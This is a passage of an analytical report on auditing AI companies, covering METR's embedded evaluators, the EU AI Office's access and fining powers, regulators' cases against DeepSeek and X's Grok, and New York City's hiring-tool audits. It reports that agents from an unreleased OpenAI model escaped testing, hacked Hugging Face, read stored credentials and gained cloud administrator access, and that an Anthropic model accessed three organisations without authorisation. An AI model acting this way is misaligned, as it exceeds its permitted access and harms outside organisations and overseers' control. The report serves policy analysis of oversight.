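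METR's record is the best reply to Gyges' suggestion that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR suggested that the company might have crossed a warning threshold. Gyges' complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time is much stronger, because it does not depend on METR's honesty.

### What nuclear inspectors have that embedded evaluators lack

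Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bak-Coleman thinks a closer model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work full-time at nuclear power plants.

The commission's regulations (section 50.70 of title 10, as it stood in 2025) required plants to give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to identification, security and safety checks. That access is very close to what Amodei and Altman promised. Plants also had to provide free office space, and their employees could not tell others on site that an inspector had arrived unless the inspector asked them to.

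However, the law requires a nuclear plant's operator to give this access. The operator cannot choose a more agreeable inspector, limit the visit to six weeks or decide which employees the inspector may approach. The inspectors work for an agency that can fine the operator or order it to shut down a reactor. METR can only publish its concerns, and only after Anthropic has removed anything it considers confidential.

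Nuclear companies pay for much of the commission's work through compulsory fees. This does not by itself make inspectors dependent on the industry, because an operator cannot stop paying if it dislikes a report. A similar levy on AI companies would be one way to provide the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer.

Legal powers would not be enough, however. Nuclear inspectors can compare what they see with the plant's licence and detailed technical rules. An AI inspector with the same powers would have few agreed measurements to enforce, so Cotra's objection would still apply.

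### Too few evaluators

Six organisations had announced roles at Anthropic or OpenAI by mid-November, and METR had a role at both. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, but not all of them could do this work. Six companies need outside auditors under the Accord alone. Microsoft is not one of them, although its chief executive has also called for embedded evaluators.

If METR placed six people at each of the Accord's signatories, as it has at Anthropic, it would need 36 people, one more than its entire staff in August. A ban on working at two companies at once would worsen the shortage, because evaluators could not move between companies as the work required.

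Evaluators' experience is also concentrated at a few companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve past assessments done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic between March 2023 and September 2026. In the same period, METR assessed Chinese models three times, without their developers' involvement. A team that knows how OpenAI records its training runs would still have to learn how Meta or Google does it.

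The money from Anthropic and Accenture could train many more evaluators, but those evaluators would come from a firm that one of the companies under evaluation pays. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. If one team writes a test that others can run, each company needs fewer specialists on site, although somebody still has to interview staff and read internal records.

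## The EU AI Office and its power to demand access

Embedded evaluators have to negotiate for access, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand it from any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The Commission can order the company to answer questions, open the model to testing or withdraw it from sale, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Commission's AI Office handles most of this enforcement. By early December the Office had sent questions but, as far as the public knows, had not demanded access to any model.

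The new powers back up duties that were already in force. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act calls these systemic risks. These providers must test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

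These duties have applied since August 2025 to models released since then. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. So the Office may have to find out when a model was released before it can ask whether the model complies.

### Requests for information

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers can answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

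If a company ignores the Commission's first request, the Commission must send a second before it can fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Some companies can expect more of these requests than others. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and Meta has not, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust and warn the rest to expect more questions, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

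The weakness of Article 91 is that a company's answers are its own account of itself. The Commission could demand a second record to check them against, such as the message board that METR's team used in the Hugging Face investigation, but only if its staff knew the record existed.

### Requests for access

*Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model to check whether a provider is complying, if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It can do this without waiting for unsatisfactory answers. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

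Less than two weeks before its powers began, the Commission set out how far this access can extend in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can include the model's weights, the servers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can cover everything the company's own employees can use, and more. Amodei and Altman promised this kind of employee-like access in September, but the Commission can fine a company for withholding it.

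The access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a company could object to handing over its weights if ordinary queries were enough. The experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that whether queries are enough would depend on what the Office was testing for.

Two details of the regulation address problems that outside evaluators have already had. The Commission can set a minimum processing speed, whereas METR's investigators had to rely on OpenAI to raise their limit. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing, which makes it harder for the company to train its next model to pass the same tests.

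The regulation does not settle who pays for the computing power. If the Office had to buy its own, three investigations a year the size of METR's, which cost $400,000, would cost it more than $1 million.

Neither article mentions a right to interview employees. The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company about its testing and safeguards. It can also send written questions, but lawyers may write the answers. If Chiodo is right that people matter more to an auditor than documents, the lack of a right to interview employees is a serious gap.

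The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but it makes the eligibility of some of the few evaluators who have worked inside a frontier company uncertain. A provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

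### Orders and fines

If the Office finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 allows it to require changes. According to Christoph, the possible orders range from complying with the Act or reducing a risk to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which companies often use to end an investigation without a finding against them.

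Under the July regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and a first look at the evidence points to a violation.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 applies the same maximum to companies that refuse to provide information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one for these refusals, 1% or €7.5 million. If the maximum for refusals were lower, a company with something serious to hide might refuse access and pay the smaller fine.

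Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of the violation to decide. Each request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten. A slow investigation therefore doesn't let a company escape a fine, but newer models may well have replaced the one that caused the problem by the time it ends.

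### Staff, money and outside experts

Published figures for the Office's staff seem to conflict mainly because they cover different groups of people. The figures come from Soares, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

| Number | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
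| 145 | Everyone in the Office's six teams | A Commission official, in Soares |
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team | The same official |
| 38 | The AI safety team | The same official |
| More than 40 | The AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds | Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | The evaluation unit | Stan |
| About 35 | People who work on enforcement | Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, in Soares |
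| 38 | Extra posts that the Commission has proposed for enforcement | Soares |

The counts of 36, 38 and more than 40 probably describe the same unit at slightly different times. Touzet's figure could refer to that unit or to the compliance team, which is about the same size. Together the two groups have 72 people, half of the Office's staff.

The 38 extra posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If the Commission got all of them and put them into those two teams, the teams would grow by about half. But the Office's pay would make the posts hard to fill. The Office also has to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

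The Commission did not state a budget for testing models when it announced the new powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times concluded in September that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

The Scientific Panel gives the Office some extra expertise. Its 60 members, who first met shortly before enforcement began, can warn the Office about a systemic risk, ask the Commission to request information from a company, and carry out evaluations themselves if the Commission appoints them. However, they are outside advisers and most presumably have other jobs, so they probably add less capacity than 60 more staff would.

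The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems. He will advise on testing models, among other subjects. A confidential whistleblower tool may be just as useful, since employees can use it to tell the Office things that their company's lawyers would leave out.

### How many people supervision would take

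The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites this number without explaining how Pour Demain arrived at it, but METR's work at Anthropic allows a rough check.

METR spent nearly 140 person-days assessing one subject at one company. If ten companies have models with systemic risk, examining each once a year on four subjects, such as biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, would take the Office 5,600 person-days at that rate, or about 25 people working 220 days a year. The present safety team could just about manage this if it did little else.

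If each company released four major models a year and the Office examined every one this thoroughly, it would need just over 100 people. That would leave fewer than 60 of the 160 to check documents, follow up incidents and run legal cases. In August the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright alone. Investigating an uncooperative company would also take longer than METR's assessment, for which Anthropic willingly supplied data and interviews.

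On these assumptions, 160 is a reasonable target, though the number of models the Office examines in depth matters much more than the number of companies. Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff, although it has no law to enforce. The Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is also larger than the AI Office, according to Christoph, and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

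### The first requests and what followed

The Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title suggests, and that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

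Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models stopped people or AI systems from stealing those models. It also asked how much access the developers gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions.

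Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the security questions. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The Office has described such informal talks as its preferred first step, according to WSGR Data Advisor. They are quicker than formal requests and may produce franker answers. But the fines for misleading information apply to formal requests, so a company probably risks less by leaving something out of an informal talk.

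In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies facing questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to incidents in which the companies' agents had hacked outside organisations. These included the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The two companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

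It is unclear whether these were new requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. But Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, as the August questions did.

In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

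On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So by then it had not demanded access to either company's models, evaluated them, or fined anyone over the incidents. No access request, evaluation or fine involving another provider of general-purpose models had become public either.

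The Office could need a long time to assess the answers if it asks for the underlying records. Reading the Hugging Face transcripts in full would take all 38 members of the safety team almost a year.

### Whether enforcement has been too slow

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology.

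Asked about the incidents on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and no longer existed only on paper. He said it was high time for the companies to get their models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. However, the Commission had not yet evaluated a model.

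Four months without a formal investigation is not especially slow compared with the Commission's record. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, within months of the rules taking effect, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks those cases still changed how platforms behaved, because the platforms saw that the Commission was willing to investigate. An AI investigation opened in December or January would follow a similar timetable.

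The Commission may also have political reasons for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law this summer, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because doing so could put the EU at an economic and geopolitical disadvantage if other countries did not follow.

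A more serious criticism is that the Office has so far relied on what companies tell it. Pour Demain and two other organisations made this point in an open letter to EU leaders in November. They want the EU to develop its own means of checking companies' claims about, for example, how much compute they used and how their models did in tests. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines.

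The Office could start small by choosing one released model, repeating some of the tests the company reported and comparing the results. Article 92 would clearly allow this if the company's earlier answers had left doubts, and 38 people could do the work. It would also show whether the Office can run a frontier model well enough to get its best performance, which it cannot learn from reading documents.

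### Models that never leave the company

An investigation of OpenAI may depend on whether the Act covers the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties to report serious incidents and secure a model begin when the provider places it on the market. The Act also exempts research and, in general, testing before release.

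OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, but this does not necessarily mean the company accepted that it had to.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. The Commission might have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents. OpenAI released it on July 9, within the period that METR's team examined. That case would work only if OpenAI offered the model in the EU by then, and in September the Commission declined to tell journalists which models were available there.

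The Commission could also focus on OpenAI's security. The Next Web reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, such as login credentials, and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If they could have reached the weights of a model already on the EU market, OpenAI may have failed to protect a model that the Act covers, even though the model that broke in was unreleased.

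The duties applied in July, but the power to fine did not begin until August 2, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish earlier conduct.

A reporting duty that clearly covered internal models might have given the Office an earlier warning. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. After a second alert on June 27, on-call staff decided the test could continue. But the company could still have waited until July unless the law also counted an escape as a serious incident before it had harmed anyone.

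It's unclear whether the Act covers internal models. If it doesn't, the Office probably can't demand to test them, however broad the July regulation is. Transluce will be able to test at least one of OpenAI's internal models because OpenAI has agreed to it.

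## Companies that refused or resisted: DeepSeek and X

OpenAI and Anthropic answered the AI Office's questions, although the Office found their documents insufficient. Other regulators have had less cooperation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, told Italy's data protection authority in January 2025 that European law did not apply to it. X, Elon Musk's social network, is challenging an EU fine in court, and Musk failed to appear when French prosecutors summoned him in a case that includes X's chatbot, Grok. But both companies have made some concessions.

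### Two days from question to ban

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek which personal data they collected, from which sources and for what purposes. It also asked for their legal basis for processing the data and whether they stored it in China, according to Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025). The companies had 20 days to answer (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*).

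DeepSeek replied the next day. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Garante called this reply "wholly insufficient" in its press release (Garante Privacy, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On January 30 it ordered both companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, and opened an investigation.

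The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), treats DeepSeek's failure to clarify the main points as a violation in itself, because the GDPR obliges companies to cooperate with the regulator. It also lists an incomplete privacy policy available only in English, data storage in China without the required safeguards, and the lack of a representative in the EU. The Garante could establish all of this from DeepSeek's reply, its privacy policy, and a look at the app stores and the website, which is perhaps a few days' work for a small team. These sources did not show what DeepSeek did with Italians' data.

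DeepSeek's argument that the GDPR did not apply to it was weak but had some basis. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and under recital 23, a website's accessibility there does not by itself prove such an offer. An English-language site run from China could fall outside the law on that basis. But DeepSeek's app had also been available in Italian app stores, and the Garante found that existing users could still log in after the company removed it.

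The order worked only in part. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, later reported that the app was gone from the stores, but the website and existing installations still worked. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers that did not include the largest ones. The Garante could not order providers to block the site, because Italian law allowed such orders for pirated football and illegal betting but not for breaches of privacy. The providers said they were open to dialogue but did not block the site.

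A company that ignores such an order risks fines and criminal penalties, but these are hard to enforce against a company with no office in the EU.

### Why blocking an app does not block the model

DeepSeek's model is also free for anyone to use and modify, as datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* points out. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computer or a rented server, and other companies can build it into their products. These copies don't need DeepSeek's app or website, so they keep working if both disappear, and DeepSeek can't switch them off.

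This gap was small for the Garante because its order covered only the two companies' handling of personal data, and a person who runs the model at home sends them none. The gap would be much larger for a regulator worried about the model's abilities, such as writing software for a cyberattack, because a block would not make existing copies any less capable.

A regulator that has a model's weights can test it without the developer's help, as the American testing centre can with Chinese open-weight models. Such tests would not have answered the Garante's questions, which were about the company's servers and records.

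### DeepSeek's agreement with another Italian authority

Later in 2025 DeepSeek cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which had objected that the company did not properly warn users about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. According to Cordone (2026), in *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*, DeepSeek agreed to show a permanent warning in Italian, translate its terms and conditions, and work on reducing hallucinations. It had 90 days from the December 16 decision to do so.

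The authority closed the case without finding a violation, on terms similar to those in its cases against the French developer Mistral and a chatbot service called NOVA AI (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). So Italian regulators could get some cooperation from DeepSeek. A banner in Italian was easy to add and revealed nothing about the company, whereas an honest answer to the Garante might have exposed how it handled data in China. The prospect of closing the case without an adverse finding may also have encouraged DeepSeek to cooperate.

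Italian officials disagreed about who should regulate DeepSeek. The Garante had hoped to use the communications authority's powers to block the chatbot. The communications authority thought that the chatbot might fall under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which it enforces in Italy, but the competition authority disagreed. A company can take advantage of such disagreements even if it has no good argument against regulation.

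### The fine for X

On December 5, 2025, after a two-year investigation, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, that its ad archive was not transparent enough, and that it failed to give researchers access to public data, according to *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

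The finding on researchers matters most for audits. The DSA gives outside researchers a right to study public data from large platforms, partly so they can look for risks the platform has missed or not disclosed. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers could no longer get X's data independently and that X's procedure for requesting it was full of obstacles. The Commission could punish X for obstructing access without knowing what the data would have shown, because the obstruction was itself a violation.

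X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two violations. On July 15, 2026, more than seven months after the decision, the Commission approved X's plan. The promised changes satisfied the Commission for the time being, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026). By then, researchers had waited more than two and a half years since the investigation began, and they still depended on X to carry out the plan.

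### Three investigations of Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in photographs by typing a short request. Some of the people were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites research that found at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Authorities in Britain, the EU and France all investigated, using different tools:

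| Authority | Start | Main tools | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | January 12, 2026 | Binding requests for information | Open in mid-October, with no provisional decision |
| European Commission | January 26, 2026 | An order to preserve documents; powers under the DSA | Undecided in early December |
| Paris prosecutor's office | January 2025, extended to Grok that November | Search of X's offices; summonses | With investigating judges since May 2026 |

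Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and asked how the images had spread so widely. By January 15, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. But Grok went on producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Checking a promise like this takes only an account and some prompts. But since February 6 it has been illegal in Britain to request an intimate image of someone without their consent (Ofcom, 2026). A tester therefore needs volunteers who agree to the use of their photographs, and nobody can safely run the same test with pictures of children.

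Ofcom also sent X a series of legally binding requests for information. While analysing the evidence, it found a separate problem with age checks. Some users who had not proved their age could still see pornography. X fixed this immediately. In October, Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation to concentrate on illegal content, without deciding whether X had broken the law (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). This saved time, but X faced no penalty for the earlier failure as a result.

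Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok app in the same way. British law generally covers illegal images from a chatbot only if users can share them with one another on the service or the chatbot finds them by searching the internet. Ofcom could therefore have power to act on an image that Grok posted on X but not on the same image made in a private chat. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation of X and xAI, Grok's developer, on February 3.

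In January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Such an order takes little staff time and makes it riskier for a company to destroy evidence, but it does not give the regulator access to the documents. If the investigation were still open in December, the Commission would need to extend the order unless it already had the documents it wanted.

The Commission had X's three annual reports on the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of them, and that in one it rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. If X could leave Grok out, any platform could avoid scrutiny of a dangerous feature by treating it as a separate service.

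X may also have had few records about Grok's safety to hand over. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

### The search in Paris

The French investigation began with X's algorithm. In July 2025 X refused to disclose details of the algorithm to the French authorities and complained of political interference, according to CSactu, a French news site for young people. Prosecutors extended the case to Holocaust denial by Grok in November and to sexual deepfakes in January 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*.

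On February 3, investigators searched X's Paris offices. The prosecutor's cybercrime section and a specialist police unit took part, and officers from Europol, the EU's police agency, were present, according to the Parquet de Paris (2026). The law firm DDG says they were looking for data on content moderation, technical information about X's algorithms, material on Grok, and internal documents about how the company made decisions.

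A police search can produce evidence that a company would not have volunteered. But it requires officers with technical training, and the search of X's Paris office came about 13 months after the investigation opened. Searches also work best where a company keeps its records and staff. The Paris office may hold useful emails, but the engineers who built Grok and the computers that run it are mostly in the United States.

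Prosecutors also invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on April 20, but neither came. On May 7 the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If Musk and Yaccarino fail to appear again, a judge can issue a warrant that has the same effect as being placed under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

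The investigation can continue without Musk, but a warrant will not make him explain how Grok works. The French authorities may also get little help from Washington. In April Musk welcomed a report that American justice officials had refused to help the French (CP24, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images*, 2026). Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) reports that in late August Johanna Brousse, the prosecutor who leads the cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, this time in a book.

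### X's objections

Musk has called the French case "politically motivated". It has expanded from manipulation of an algorithm to include child abuse images, and Brousse has also reported possible market manipulation to the American stock market regulator. A company could reasonably suspect prosecutors of searching until they found something to charge, but Grok's images were public, and British and EU regulators opened their own investigations within weeks.

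X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the €120 million fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". American officials have described the DSA as censorship. The Commission replied that it had a sovereign right to make laws protecting its citizens and that it had plenty of evidence for the court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

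The argument about jurisdiction is hard to accept in X's case, because X has users and offices in the EU. The concern about free speech is more serious, because a regulator that can demand changes to a platform could misuse that power. That concern applies less to the fine, which was for a misleading checkmark and a lack of transparency, than it would to an order to remove particular opinions.

### Which tools work

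If a company has no office or representative in the territory, a regulator can try to cut off its service through app stores, internet providers or payment companies. This takes few staff and can be very fast where the law already allows it. Ofcom would have to ask a court, which would approve a block only to prevent significant harm. A successful block may protect the public, but it does not replace an audit because it gives the regulator no information about the model.

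A company that answers but disputes the regulator's powers can take up years of lawyers' time. A preservation order protects the evidence in the meantime, and a search can secure some of it if the company has premises nearby. Only a court can settle the dispute, and the regulator needs specialists throughout to interpret what it seizes. Where the company's objection has some merit, as with the separate Grok app, clearer law would help more than extra staff.

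If a company complies slowly, specific demands with deadlines seem to work best. X quickly closed the gap in its age checks after Ofcom identified it. X also met the targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster, and now sends Ofcom quarterly performance reports. But Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled that content. Someone also has to check each quarterly report, and the published accounts give dates but no staff numbers, so it is unclear how many people this supervision requires.

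### Whether fines secure cooperation

X did not publish its revenue when the Commission fined it, as it was privately owned. For a company with annual revenue of €2.5 billion, the €120 million fine would be 4.8% of revenue. Article 74 of the DSA allows fines of up to 6%, twice the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models. Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) that the fine was lower than expected and that the Commission did not base it on the revenue of Musk's other businesses.

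The fine would be less than 2% of such a company's revenue over the roughly 31 months from the start of the investigation to the approved plan. If breaking the rules earned or saved the company more than that, the fine alone would give it no financial reason to hurry. The court case adds further delay, and nearly ten months after the fine, the two sides were still preparing to argue it.

Daily penalties are a better answer to delay. Article 76 of the DSA allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with a decision. On annual turnover of €2.5 billion, that is about €340,000 a day, or €125 million a year, so each further year of resistance could cost more than the original fine. The threat of these penalties may be why X submitted a plan to the Commission while contesting the decision.

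Fines for refusing to answer regulators can be much too small. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks but only £30,000 for ignoring a binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The provider then introduced age checks. Ignoring the request did not protect it, because anyone who visited the site could see that the checks were missing. But an AI company hiding a dangerous test result that nobody outside could discover would be better off paying £30,000 than disclosing it.

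## Laws that require private audits: New York City and Illinois

The regulators that dealt with DeepSeek and X checked the companies with their own staff. A legislature can avoid much of the expense of such checks by requiring companies to hire private auditors and publish the results. New York City has required this since July 2023 for software that screens job applicants, and Illinois will require it from 2028 for the largest AI developers. The New York City law has been in force long enough for researchers to see how this approach can fail.

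### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers in the city that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They may use a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

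The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor works out what share of applicants the tool selected, then compares it with the group that did best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 120 of 300 men (40%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that score applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

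Under the four-fifths rule, American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help somebody sue under another law.

The ratio is closely related to the fairness gap in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. Auditors in that experiment needed many outputs but gained little from seeing inside the model, so a New York audit should be one of the easier audits to do well.

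### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and looked for audits from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%). In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for longer and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

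These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if its score or ranking is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of a tool meets any of these conditions.

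So an employer that has posted nothing may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation that *Null Compliance* calls "null compliance". *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, blames industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

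Employers also have a financial reason not to publish a bad audit. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost much more. *Null Compliance* found early audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. The results may look this good because employers with worse ones chose not to publish them.

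### What the auditors could not get

Most employers lease their hiring software, and the vendor holds much of the data. The law puts duties only on employers because many vendors are based outside New York, beyond the city's jurisdiction. The employer that hires an auditor may therefore not have the records, and the law doesn't require the vendor to provide them. *Auditing Work* quotes one auditor who said that getting the data meant being "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between their clients and the vendors had kept them from getting necessary data.

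Some employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex, and concluded that their tools could not be biased. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess these details, but auditors said it still happened, often based on applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing the data. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave excellent results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* criticizes the city's rules more broadly for largely letting auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

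Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer uses it to select 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another uses it to select 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.6 for women at the first employer and 0.6 for men at the second. In the combined data, the tool has selected 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's own worked example appears to merge data in this way, across positions as well as employers. Pooling gives small employers enough data for an audit, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the report.

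If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data instead, as auditors did in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, which doesn't test the tool.

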